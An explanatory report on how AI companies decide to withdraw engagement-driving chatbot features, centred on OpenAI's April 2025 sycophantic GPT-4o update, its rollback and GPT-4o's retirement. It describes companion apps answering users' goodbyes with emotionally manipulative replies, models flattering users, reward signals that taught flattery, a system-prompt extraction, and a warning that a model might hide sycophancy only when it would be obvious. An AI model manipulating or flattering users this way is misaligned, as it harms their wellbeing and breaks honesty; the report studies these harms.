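# How AI companies decide which engagement-driving product features to abandon

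## What counts as an engagement-driving feature, and who can withdraw one

Companies often change how their AI chatbots behave, and some changes bring people back more frequently. A chatbot may become warmer, play a friend or lover, or end its answers with an offer to keep going. Since 2023, several companies have withdrawn, restricted or cancelled such features, including OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Concern for users was seldom the only reason. A feature that worries a safety team may also be expensive to run, little used or central to a lawsuit, and the company chooses which of these reasons to give in public.

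### How companies measure engagement

Engagement means how much and how often people use a product. Companies count daily and weekly users, the number of different people who open the product at least once in a day or a week. They also track the return rate, the share of users who come back within a day or a week, and session length, the time a person spends in one visit. A product can rank high on one measure and low on another. Someone who asks ChatGPT one quick question every morning returns daily but has very short sessions, while a role-play app can have far fewer users who stay for hours. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT. To learn whether a change raises any of these figures, a company runs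 an A/B test, giving two versions to random groups of users and comparing the results.

A subscription business depends on renewals. A subscriber who stops opening the app will eventually cancel, and a free user who never returns will never start paying. Under a flat monthly fee, extra hours of chat use computing time without bringing in revenue, so in principle such a business should care more about return rate than session length. Companion apps often have other income too. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes how the companion apps Replika and Nomi sell subscriptions and also charge, through in-app currencies, for AI "selfies" and extra chat features. Longer sessions give these apps more chances to sell those extras.

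OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told the New York Times that the company watches whether users return because "that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Return rate had become an important measure at the company by April 2025, and that October an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Whether returning shows usefulness depends a good deal on the feature.

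### The features at issue

An engagement-driving feature is any feature or model behaviour that increases use, whether or not anyone designed it to. Model personality covers tone, warmth and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Personality is the hardest such feature to define, because it emerges from training and can change in an update meant for something else. It seems to affect use. In an experiment by Fang and colleagues, people spent 6.16 minutes a day with an expressive voice version of ChatGPT and 5.56 with a more reserved one.

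Companion characters are personas for friendship, romance or role-play. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI offers millions of characters, many made by users. Most conversation on these apps is open-ended chat, which has no set task or end point. Erotic and romantic modes overlap with companions but raise separate questions about age and payment, since a company can sell them separately, as Replika once did. Users can feel something close to grief when a company removes a companion's features.

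Some prompts only prolong a conversation. The best evidence on them comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a study of what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to software. On Flourish, a well-being app, 11.5% of 20,810 conversations contained a farewell, and across the study's datasets, longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

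The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving, and the researchers recorded the companion's reply. Two coders judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
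| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average usually cited from this study, 37.4%, excludes Flourish. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to make the user feel they were leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, pressed the user with questions, hinted at something the user would miss, described holding the user back by force, or ignored the goodbye. Because a model played the user, the rates describe default replies after a short chat, and a person who has had a companion for two years might get different replies. An outside audit also cannot establish that anyone at these companies wrote the manipulative replies on purpose.

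The same researchers measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. People who got the plain goodbye sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed another 16 seconds, while those who got "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 and stayed another 98 seconds. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, accounted for the extra messages. In about three quarters of 250 conversations where people wrote again, they repeated that they wanted to leave.

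In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to quit the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 for the plain goodbye and 74 for the reply in which the companion grabbed the user's arm. The curiosity hook averaged 43, which was not measurably different from the plain goodbye. It had also held people longest, so a company looking only at usage and complaints would have no reason to remove it.

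### Why more use can accompany harm

Psychologists separate liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as in gambling. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with chatbots. They added or subtracted a fixed pattern in one model's internal activity to make versions ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. About 2,000 British adults then each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

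In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People with the warmer versions also reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, with no detectable gain in emotional or social health. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, though twice as many came to want it and like it more. A short A/B test would measure the early appeal but miss most of the decline, and Kirk and colleagues make the same point about the brief preference ratings that companies use in training.

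Flattery works in a similar way. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54.6% of 500 people who tried three unlabelled chatbots chose the sycophantic one over a neutral and a challenging one. In a separate three-week trial, people with a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contacts than people with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. Usage figures would not have shown this small effect.

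### The heaviest users

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a pair of studies on emotional use of ChatGPT. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Of these responses, 1,743 came from "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice-mode messages on at least one day. Emotional content was rare overall and concentrated in a small group of users. Power users and ordinary users differed only slightly in their survey answers, though power users were somewhat more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and somewhat more distressed when its voice or personality changed.

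The second was a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. Across all conditions, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on it and showed more signs of compulsive use.

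The link between heavy use and loneliness is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, but participants chose how long they spent with the chatbot. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have talked more, or something else, such as a divorce, may have caused both. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished. Jason Phang of OpenAI told Platformer that the findings were "correlations from a preliminary study".

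A company can still use a correlation of this kind to decide where to investigate. The correlation also weakens the assumption that a product best serves the people who use it most. But the company can't use it to predict that a time limit, or the removal of a feature, would make those people better off.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up intense use had lower well-being, and less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. This supports the 2025 finding but doesn't settle its cause, because the follow-up lost nearly two thirds of the sample and users weren't randomly assigned. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months and found evidence in both directions. More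 social chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single-question measure. On a broader measure, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling disconnected.

The strongest causal evidence so far comes from an experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a randomly assigned period of either one day or two weeks. The two-week group met more people in person and became less lonely, though only by a tenth of a standard deviation. Their wider well-being did not change. The results did not depend on how long people used AI each day, but people with older accounts benefited more. AI use can therefore add to loneliness, but the experiment does not confirm that the heaviest daily users suffer most. Most participants also used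 ChatGPT mainly for work, and they gave up every assistant at once, which is very different from losing a single flirtatious character.

Other trials point the other way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people in which daily chats with a companion had no overall effect on loneliness compared with word games, and the word games were more habit-forming. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that using Flourish, the app with no manipulative goodbyes, improved mood and reduced loneliness. An app's design and the user's state seem to matter at least as much as hours of use.

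### Who takes part in a decision

OpenAI's inner workings are the best documented of any AI company's. A product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, tracks usage. A team called Model Behavior is responsible for the chatbot's tone and tests new versions by talking to them. Johannes Heidecke's safety systems group works on risks to users. Any of these teams can object to a release, but only a launch-blocking objection stops the release until someone resolves it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, can overrule a team or announce a change himself. OpenAI has also set up a council of outside mental health experts, which can advise the company but doesn't make the decision.

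People outside the company can make it harder to keep a feature or to withdraw one. Investors rarely pick features, but a firm that needs billions of dollars from them is under pressure not to report falling use. Families who sue can make a feature expensive to keep long before a judge rules, and OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. Regulators can order a change, and the supplier of the underlying model can in effect do the same. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together after a dispute among OpenAI's staff about emotional dependence, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

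A company can withdraw a feature in several ways. A rollback quickly returns users to an earlier version after a release, but it also restores any faults that version had. Retirement permanently removes a model from a product, so people attached to that model cannot return to it. An age restriction withdraws the feature from minors but keeps it for adults. It works only as well as the company's age assurance, its methods of estimating or verifying users' ages. A company can also cancel a feature before launch. This loses the fewest users but is the hardest option to study, because nobody measured how much use the feature would have brought.

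### Weighing the evidence

A useful account of a withdrawal covers who objected, what the company measured, who decided, what the company gave up and what it offered instead. The sources for this information have different weaknesses.

Company posts are reliable about what changed and when, since users would notice a false account at once. They are much less reliable about why, and their numbers need checking. OpenAI announced that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that this amounts to 560,000 people, and clinicians told them the company may be understating the risk. Admissions that hurt the company deserve more trust. This is one reason to take the 2025 studies seriously, since OpenAI's own researchers helped write them.

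Employees can reveal what company posts leave out. The Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs. Those with approval have a reason to speak kindly of the company, and former employees may have a grievance. A claim that four employees make separately, or that a memo backs up, is much stronger evidence than one person's memory of a meeting. The Times also has its own interests, since it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Its reporters wrote that voice mode made no difference in the month-long trial, but the researchers found that voice users did somewhat better than text users at average levels of use and lost that advantage with heavier use.

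Court documents vary most in reliability. A complaint is one side's allegations, and a judge may never test them if the parties settle. Internal emails and test results attached as exhibits are better evidence because employees wrote them before they had a case to defend, though each side picks the ones that help it. Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath. Bankruptcy papers can reveal debts and running costs that a private company would otherwise keep to itself, which sometimes explain a withdrawal better than the company's announcement did.

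## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because ChatGPT had started to flatter people excessively. A sample of users had liked the new version when OpenAI tested it before the release. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Employees later gave their own accounts to the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

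### How return rate came to matter

In its early years OpenAI judged a release mainly by whether the demonstration impressed people. Nick Turley, who joined in the summer of 2022, had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, which count users. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because researchers didn't see why it mattered whether people used "the thing". By April 2025 how often users came back had become an important measure of success, and Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update.

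The Wall Street Journal described the same culture that December in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; reposted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). Staff could see GPT-4o's contribution to daily user numbers on internal dashboards, and heard about it in town-hall meetings and on the company's Slack.

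A product's return rate gives little indication of why people came back. It counts a person who wants help with a spreadsheet the same as one who wants to hear more about their cosmic destiny.

### Choosing version HH

OpenAI's engineers build an update by making many small changes to the training process, testing each one separately and combining the promising ones into a single model. For the April update, they produced many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They then ran A/B tests on real users with the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety.

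Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither the reporters nor OpenAI gave the size of the increase.

HH still had to go through the Model Behavior team's hands-on test, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, which they identified as sycophancy. OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave, the Model Spec, supported the team's objection. As Fortune noted, it said that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them".

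OpenAI has said it had to decide whether "subjective flags" from expert testers were enough reason to hold back an update that had done well in evaluations and A/B tests. It launched the update, and has since described that decision as "the wrong call". No published account names the person who made the decision, although Turley was overseeing the update and Sam Altman announced it.

### Four days of HH

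The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The official release note, quoted by BGR, listed better problem-solving and "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive" in guiding conversations. "More proactive" may be a favourable description of the habit that had worried the Model Behavior team.

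Users began complaining at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. When the reporter Sharon Goldman asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, ChatGPT called her material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), she admitted that the praise felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. The Decoder reported that Altman conceded that the model "glazes too much", using slang for flattery, and promised a fix.

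OpenAI spent the weekend watching usage and feedback. By Sunday 27 April it had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, which is much faster than replacing a model. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the wording before and after the change. By his account, the old prompt included "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included "be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

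A new prompt can suppress the most obvious sycophancy without changing what a model learned in training. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned Goldman that telling a model not to be sycophantic might in practice teach it to avoid sycophancy "when it'll be obvious".

On Monday 28 April OpenAI began the full rollback, and the ChatGPT teams gathered in a makeshift war room at the company's San Francisco headquarters to find out what had gone wrong. Replacing the model took about 24 hours because engineers had to avoid causing new faults. Altman said the rollback was complete for free users by Tuesday afternoon and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day.

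OpenAI said it withdrew the update because of its effect on users. In its first post, it said sycophantic conversations could be "uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress", and in its second it added concerns about mental health, emotional reliance and risky behaviour. The timing suggests that public embarrassment also played a part. Nobody could have measured a change in users' mental health over one weekend, and the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT and died that April, did not sue until August. By Sunday, however, OpenAI faced a very large number of public complaints about behaviour that its own rules prohibited.

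The company gave up whatever increase in users returning daily HH had produced. It promised users more control, with a choice of several default personalities and a way to give feedback during a conversation. These controls would help people who dislike flattery much more than people who enjoy it and don't recognise it as flattery.

### How training rewarded flattery

After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it further on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, each of which measures something different, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec or popular with users. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their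 relative weights shape how the model behaves. In its simplest form, the calculation is a weighted sum:

total reward = (weight 1 × signal 1) + (weight 2 × signal 2) + …

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose a user describes the soggy cereal cafe, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering one. The main signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.5. Users rate flattery more highly, so the thumbs signal gives the candid answer 0.3 and the flattering answer 0.9. The candid answer wins on the main signal alone, and it still wins, by 0.875 to 0.725, if OpenAI adds the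 thumbs signal at a quarter of the main signal's weight. Above half the weight, the flattering answer wins. At three quarters, for instance, it wins by 1.175 to 1.025. Training repeats this comparison across a vast number of prompts, so the model learns a general habit of flattering users.

Users also give a thumbs-up within seconds, before they have acted on the advice. In its first post, OpenAI blamed this, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

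The thumbs signal was probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory (information from a user's earlier conversations) and added fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial in its own test, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they tipped the model into sycophancy. Separate tests would be bad at revealing such a combined effect. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

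It is also unclear how new the reliance on user feedback was. Simon Willison, an independent software developer commenting on the second post (Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*), was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs data this way for the first time, since it had been collecting the data for years. But OpenAI's first post describes teaching models with thumbs data as routine. The two posts are consistent if the April update used the data in a new form or gave it more weight, but OpenAI doesn't say so in either post.

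Schechner and colleagues traced the wider practice back to earlier versions of GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on the results. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. One person who had worked on the model said the method's effect on daily users was a "wow" bump, but was not referring to HH specifically.

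OpenAI says it later adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. It continued to train on that feedback. In December 2025, under competitive pressure from Google, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

### Why the reviews missed it

OpenAI put new versions through four kinds of review, and HH passed or survived all of them.

Offline evaluations use prepared sets of questions to test a model on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and on its chat performance and personality. HH generally did well. None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic, a competitor, had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

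Testers noticed a problem during spot checks, informally called "vibe checks", but they had no number to compare with the A/B results and no agreed threshold for stopping a release. OpenAI says some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy.

The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, such as people who want help with an attack. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. These tests largely didn't cover whether the model gave too much encouragement to well-meaning users who asked for an opinion on a bad plan. OpenAI measured some other kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, but mainly to track progress. It reserved its more intensive checks, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for the most advanced models and risky new products, and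 it expected this update to be fairly subtle.

Small-scale A/B tests compared thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. Much of the apparent evidence that HH was better wasn't independent of its training. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up, so a test that counts thumbs-ups partly measures whether the training worked. If users reward flattery, the same mistake affects both the training and the review.

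Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agreed, and promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first and block launches over behaviour problems.

### Do people prefer flattery?

OpenAI has not published the A/B results, but outside researchers have tested the same preference. The most thorough study is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed things that users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. When users of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases. One of the models was a November 2024 version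 of GPT-4o, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the tendency existed months before the April 2025 update.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, such as one over household chores, and read a reply that either supported them or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

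People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats and in one of the imagined disputes, they said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions, and reported 6% to 9% more trust in it. After the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

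These results fit what employees said about HH, but Cheng and colleagues measured stated intentions after a single session, while OpenAI could watch whether people came back. Each person in the experiments talked to a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of them, so part of the 13% may come from people avoiding criticism. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. OpenAI's A/B test compared HH with other versions of GPT-4o, which were presumably all fairly agreeable, so the gap there could have been much smaller.

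Many people complained about HH, which is odd if people like flattery. One possible explanation is that the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not resemble the rest. These users could also compare screenshots. A user told that an idea is brilliant has some reason to believe it, but much less after seeing that thousands of others were told the same thing. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may change when sycophancy becomes visible. An A/B test doesn't let participants make that comparison, because each sees only their own conversations.

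### What a small A/B test can detect

Even if OpenAI had looked for serious harm in its A/B tests, a small test would probably have missed it for statistical reasons. Suppose a company gives 10,000 people the old version of a chatbot and another 10,000 the new one. The share who return the next day is 50% with the old version and 52% with the new one. Over a week, signs of a rare and serious problem appear in 0.07% of the first group and 0.105% of the second. That is a 50% increase, but only from 7 people to 10 or 11.

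To judge whether a difference is more than chance, statisticians divide it by its standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce. For two groups of n people with rates p₁ and p₂, the result is:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

By convention, a z above about 2 counts as a detectable difference.

| Outcome (illustrative) | Old version | New version | z | People per group for 80% power |
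|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned the next day | 5,000 (50%) | 5,200 (52%) | 2.8 | 9,800 |
| Showed signs of a rare harm | 7 (0.07%) | 10.5 (0.105%) | 0.8 | 112,000 |

The last column gives the group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test is just large enough to detect the change in the return rate. It would need to be about 11 times as large to detect the rare harm, because a change from 7 people to 10 or 11 could easily be due to chance. A manager looking at the results would see a clear gain and no detectable harm. Across the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, the same increase in harm would mean 175,000 more people a week showing signs of the problem.

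The 0.07% in the example is OpenAI's real estimate of the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In the same post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The 50% increase in the example is invented, and nobody knows whether HH raised any of these rates. The estimates date from October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default, and they count people who show signs of a problem, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it.

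OpenAI could easily have run a larger test, since two groups of 112,000 people come to less than 0.05% of its weekly users at the time. In the example, though, about 39 extra people would show signs of the problem during the test. The test would also have to run for weeks if the harm takes that long to develop.

All of this assumes that the company measures the harm. In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Even a test with a million people in each group would not have detected an increase in either.

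Counting cases is also difficult. OpenAI compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector in the example caught every real case but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users, each group would need about 240,000 people instead of 112,000. Judging the chatbot's replies is hard too. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular responses to distressed users were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

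### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the New York Times agree on the outline of events but disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, though some testers found the model "slightly" off. The Times's sources say OpenAI's Model Behavior team identified the problem as sycophancy and opened a Slack channel to discuss it.

The Times's version is more convincing on this point, because three employees described the Slack channel and OpenAI had a reason to present the warning as vague. Both statements could still be literally true. OpenAI's refers only to its hands-on testing, and the company wrote in the same post that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Staff may have raised the concern on Slack without it reaching the formal test results.

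If nobody recognised the problem, a sycophancy test would do much to prevent a repeat. If staff recognised it but were overruled, a new test would help only if a bad result could outweigh a rise in daily users.

The accounts also describe HH's success differently. OpenAI says that test users "liked" the model. Its posts mention usage patterns only in a general list of what its A/B tests measure, and they do not mention return rate. In the Times's account, the higher rate of daily return was one of the two things that made HH stand out. So in OpenAI's version the company trusted its users' opinions too much, and the Times's version adds that it wanted users to return daily. The employees' description fits what Turley said on the record about the importance of usage figures. How much the return rate counted in the final decision is still unknown.

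### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI told users that they now had "an earlier version with more balanced behavior", which staff called GG. It dated from late March, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025) said the model felt "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative" and used fewer emojis. *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (Willison, 2025) noted at the time that it ranked second on LM Arena, where people compare models, behind only Google's Gemini 2.5.

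GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which include both GG and HH, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI could have gone back further, to a version from before March, but GG had brought improvements in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. A model's personality and its technical skills come from the same training, so OpenAI couldn't have combined an older personality with those improvements without training another version.

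The rollback therefore replaced HH, the version that had embarrassed OpenAI, with GG, which had a milder form of the same fault. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI accurately described it as more balanced than HH, but the post did not tell users that GG was also sycophantic. That spring, the company declared a "code orange", an internal alert, over sycophancy and assigned more people to work on it.

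Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters did not establish which version each person had used, and at least one of the conversations began before the April update existed. The update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for crises that developed over weeks or months. OpenAI made GPT-5, a less flattering model, the default in August 2025, but GPT-4o stayed available to some users until February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

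## The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

The April rollback left ChatGPT with the March version of GPT-4o, which was milder than the withdrawn update but still sycophantic. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it to paying users within days and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company mainly cited low use as the reason for the retirement. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that officials also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

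### Removal and return in August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from most users' accounts. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, longer than any model since the original ChatGPT.

OpenAI presented the switch to GPT-5 as an upgrade. In discussing safety, it also said GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. The Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by To Vima, noted that the removal came as the press was reporting cases of delusional psychosis among users. Safety is therefore a plausible second motive, but the Journal quotes nobody who gave it as the reason for the August decision.

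Users protested within hours. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend" (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*). Altman soon gave way, writing on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). He said paying users could keep the model and that OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. He also promised "plenty of notice" (TechBriefly, 2026, *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month*).

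OpenAI later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company also had a commercial reason to restore the model, because these subscribers were paying customers and free users who missed GPT-4o now had a reason to subscribe. No source shows that OpenAI restored it to sell subscriptions. But safety can't explain the reversal, because OpenAI considered GPT-4o worse on emotional reliance and gave it back to some of the people most attached to it.

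### What the protesters wanted

The protest took its name from the hashtag #keep4o, and two researchers have studied it on X. Lai collected the 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made with the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two coders read them all. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both. More than half fitted none of the study's ten categories.

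Lai then searched the posts for language about losing a choice. Of the posts that contained it, 27.7% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%. Posts about lost choice were not measurably more likely to express grief. This suggests that part of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change, and that some users might have accepted a slower one. The evidence is weak, though, because people who write "forced" may also be more likely to write about rights.

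Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted the posts into categories. Some 22,879 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could give more than one:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
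| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |

Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked it to restore or keep the model. Only about 2% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

Wu's percentages are provisional. A human researcher has checked the coding of reasons on only 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, and nobody has yet checked the coding of demands the same way. Both studies also selected people who were already using a protest hashtag, so they can show what the protesters wanted but not how common those views were among GPT-4o's users.

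### A "Code Orange" over daily users

People involved in training GPT-4o told the Journal that staff credited the model with helping ChatGPT achieve big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 137,154 posts from ChatGPT's main Reddit forum, found that posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about becoming attached to it, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Forum posts show what people find worth discussing, and the analysis can't separate the model's effect from that of other changes to ChatGPT around that time. Still, the posts suggest that the attachment began long before the April 2025 update.

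OpenAI had already begun to limit subscribers' use of the restored model. In late September 2025, Nick Turley confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. A user who had selected GPT-4o could therefore get a reply from a different model when they wanted GPT-4o's sympathy.

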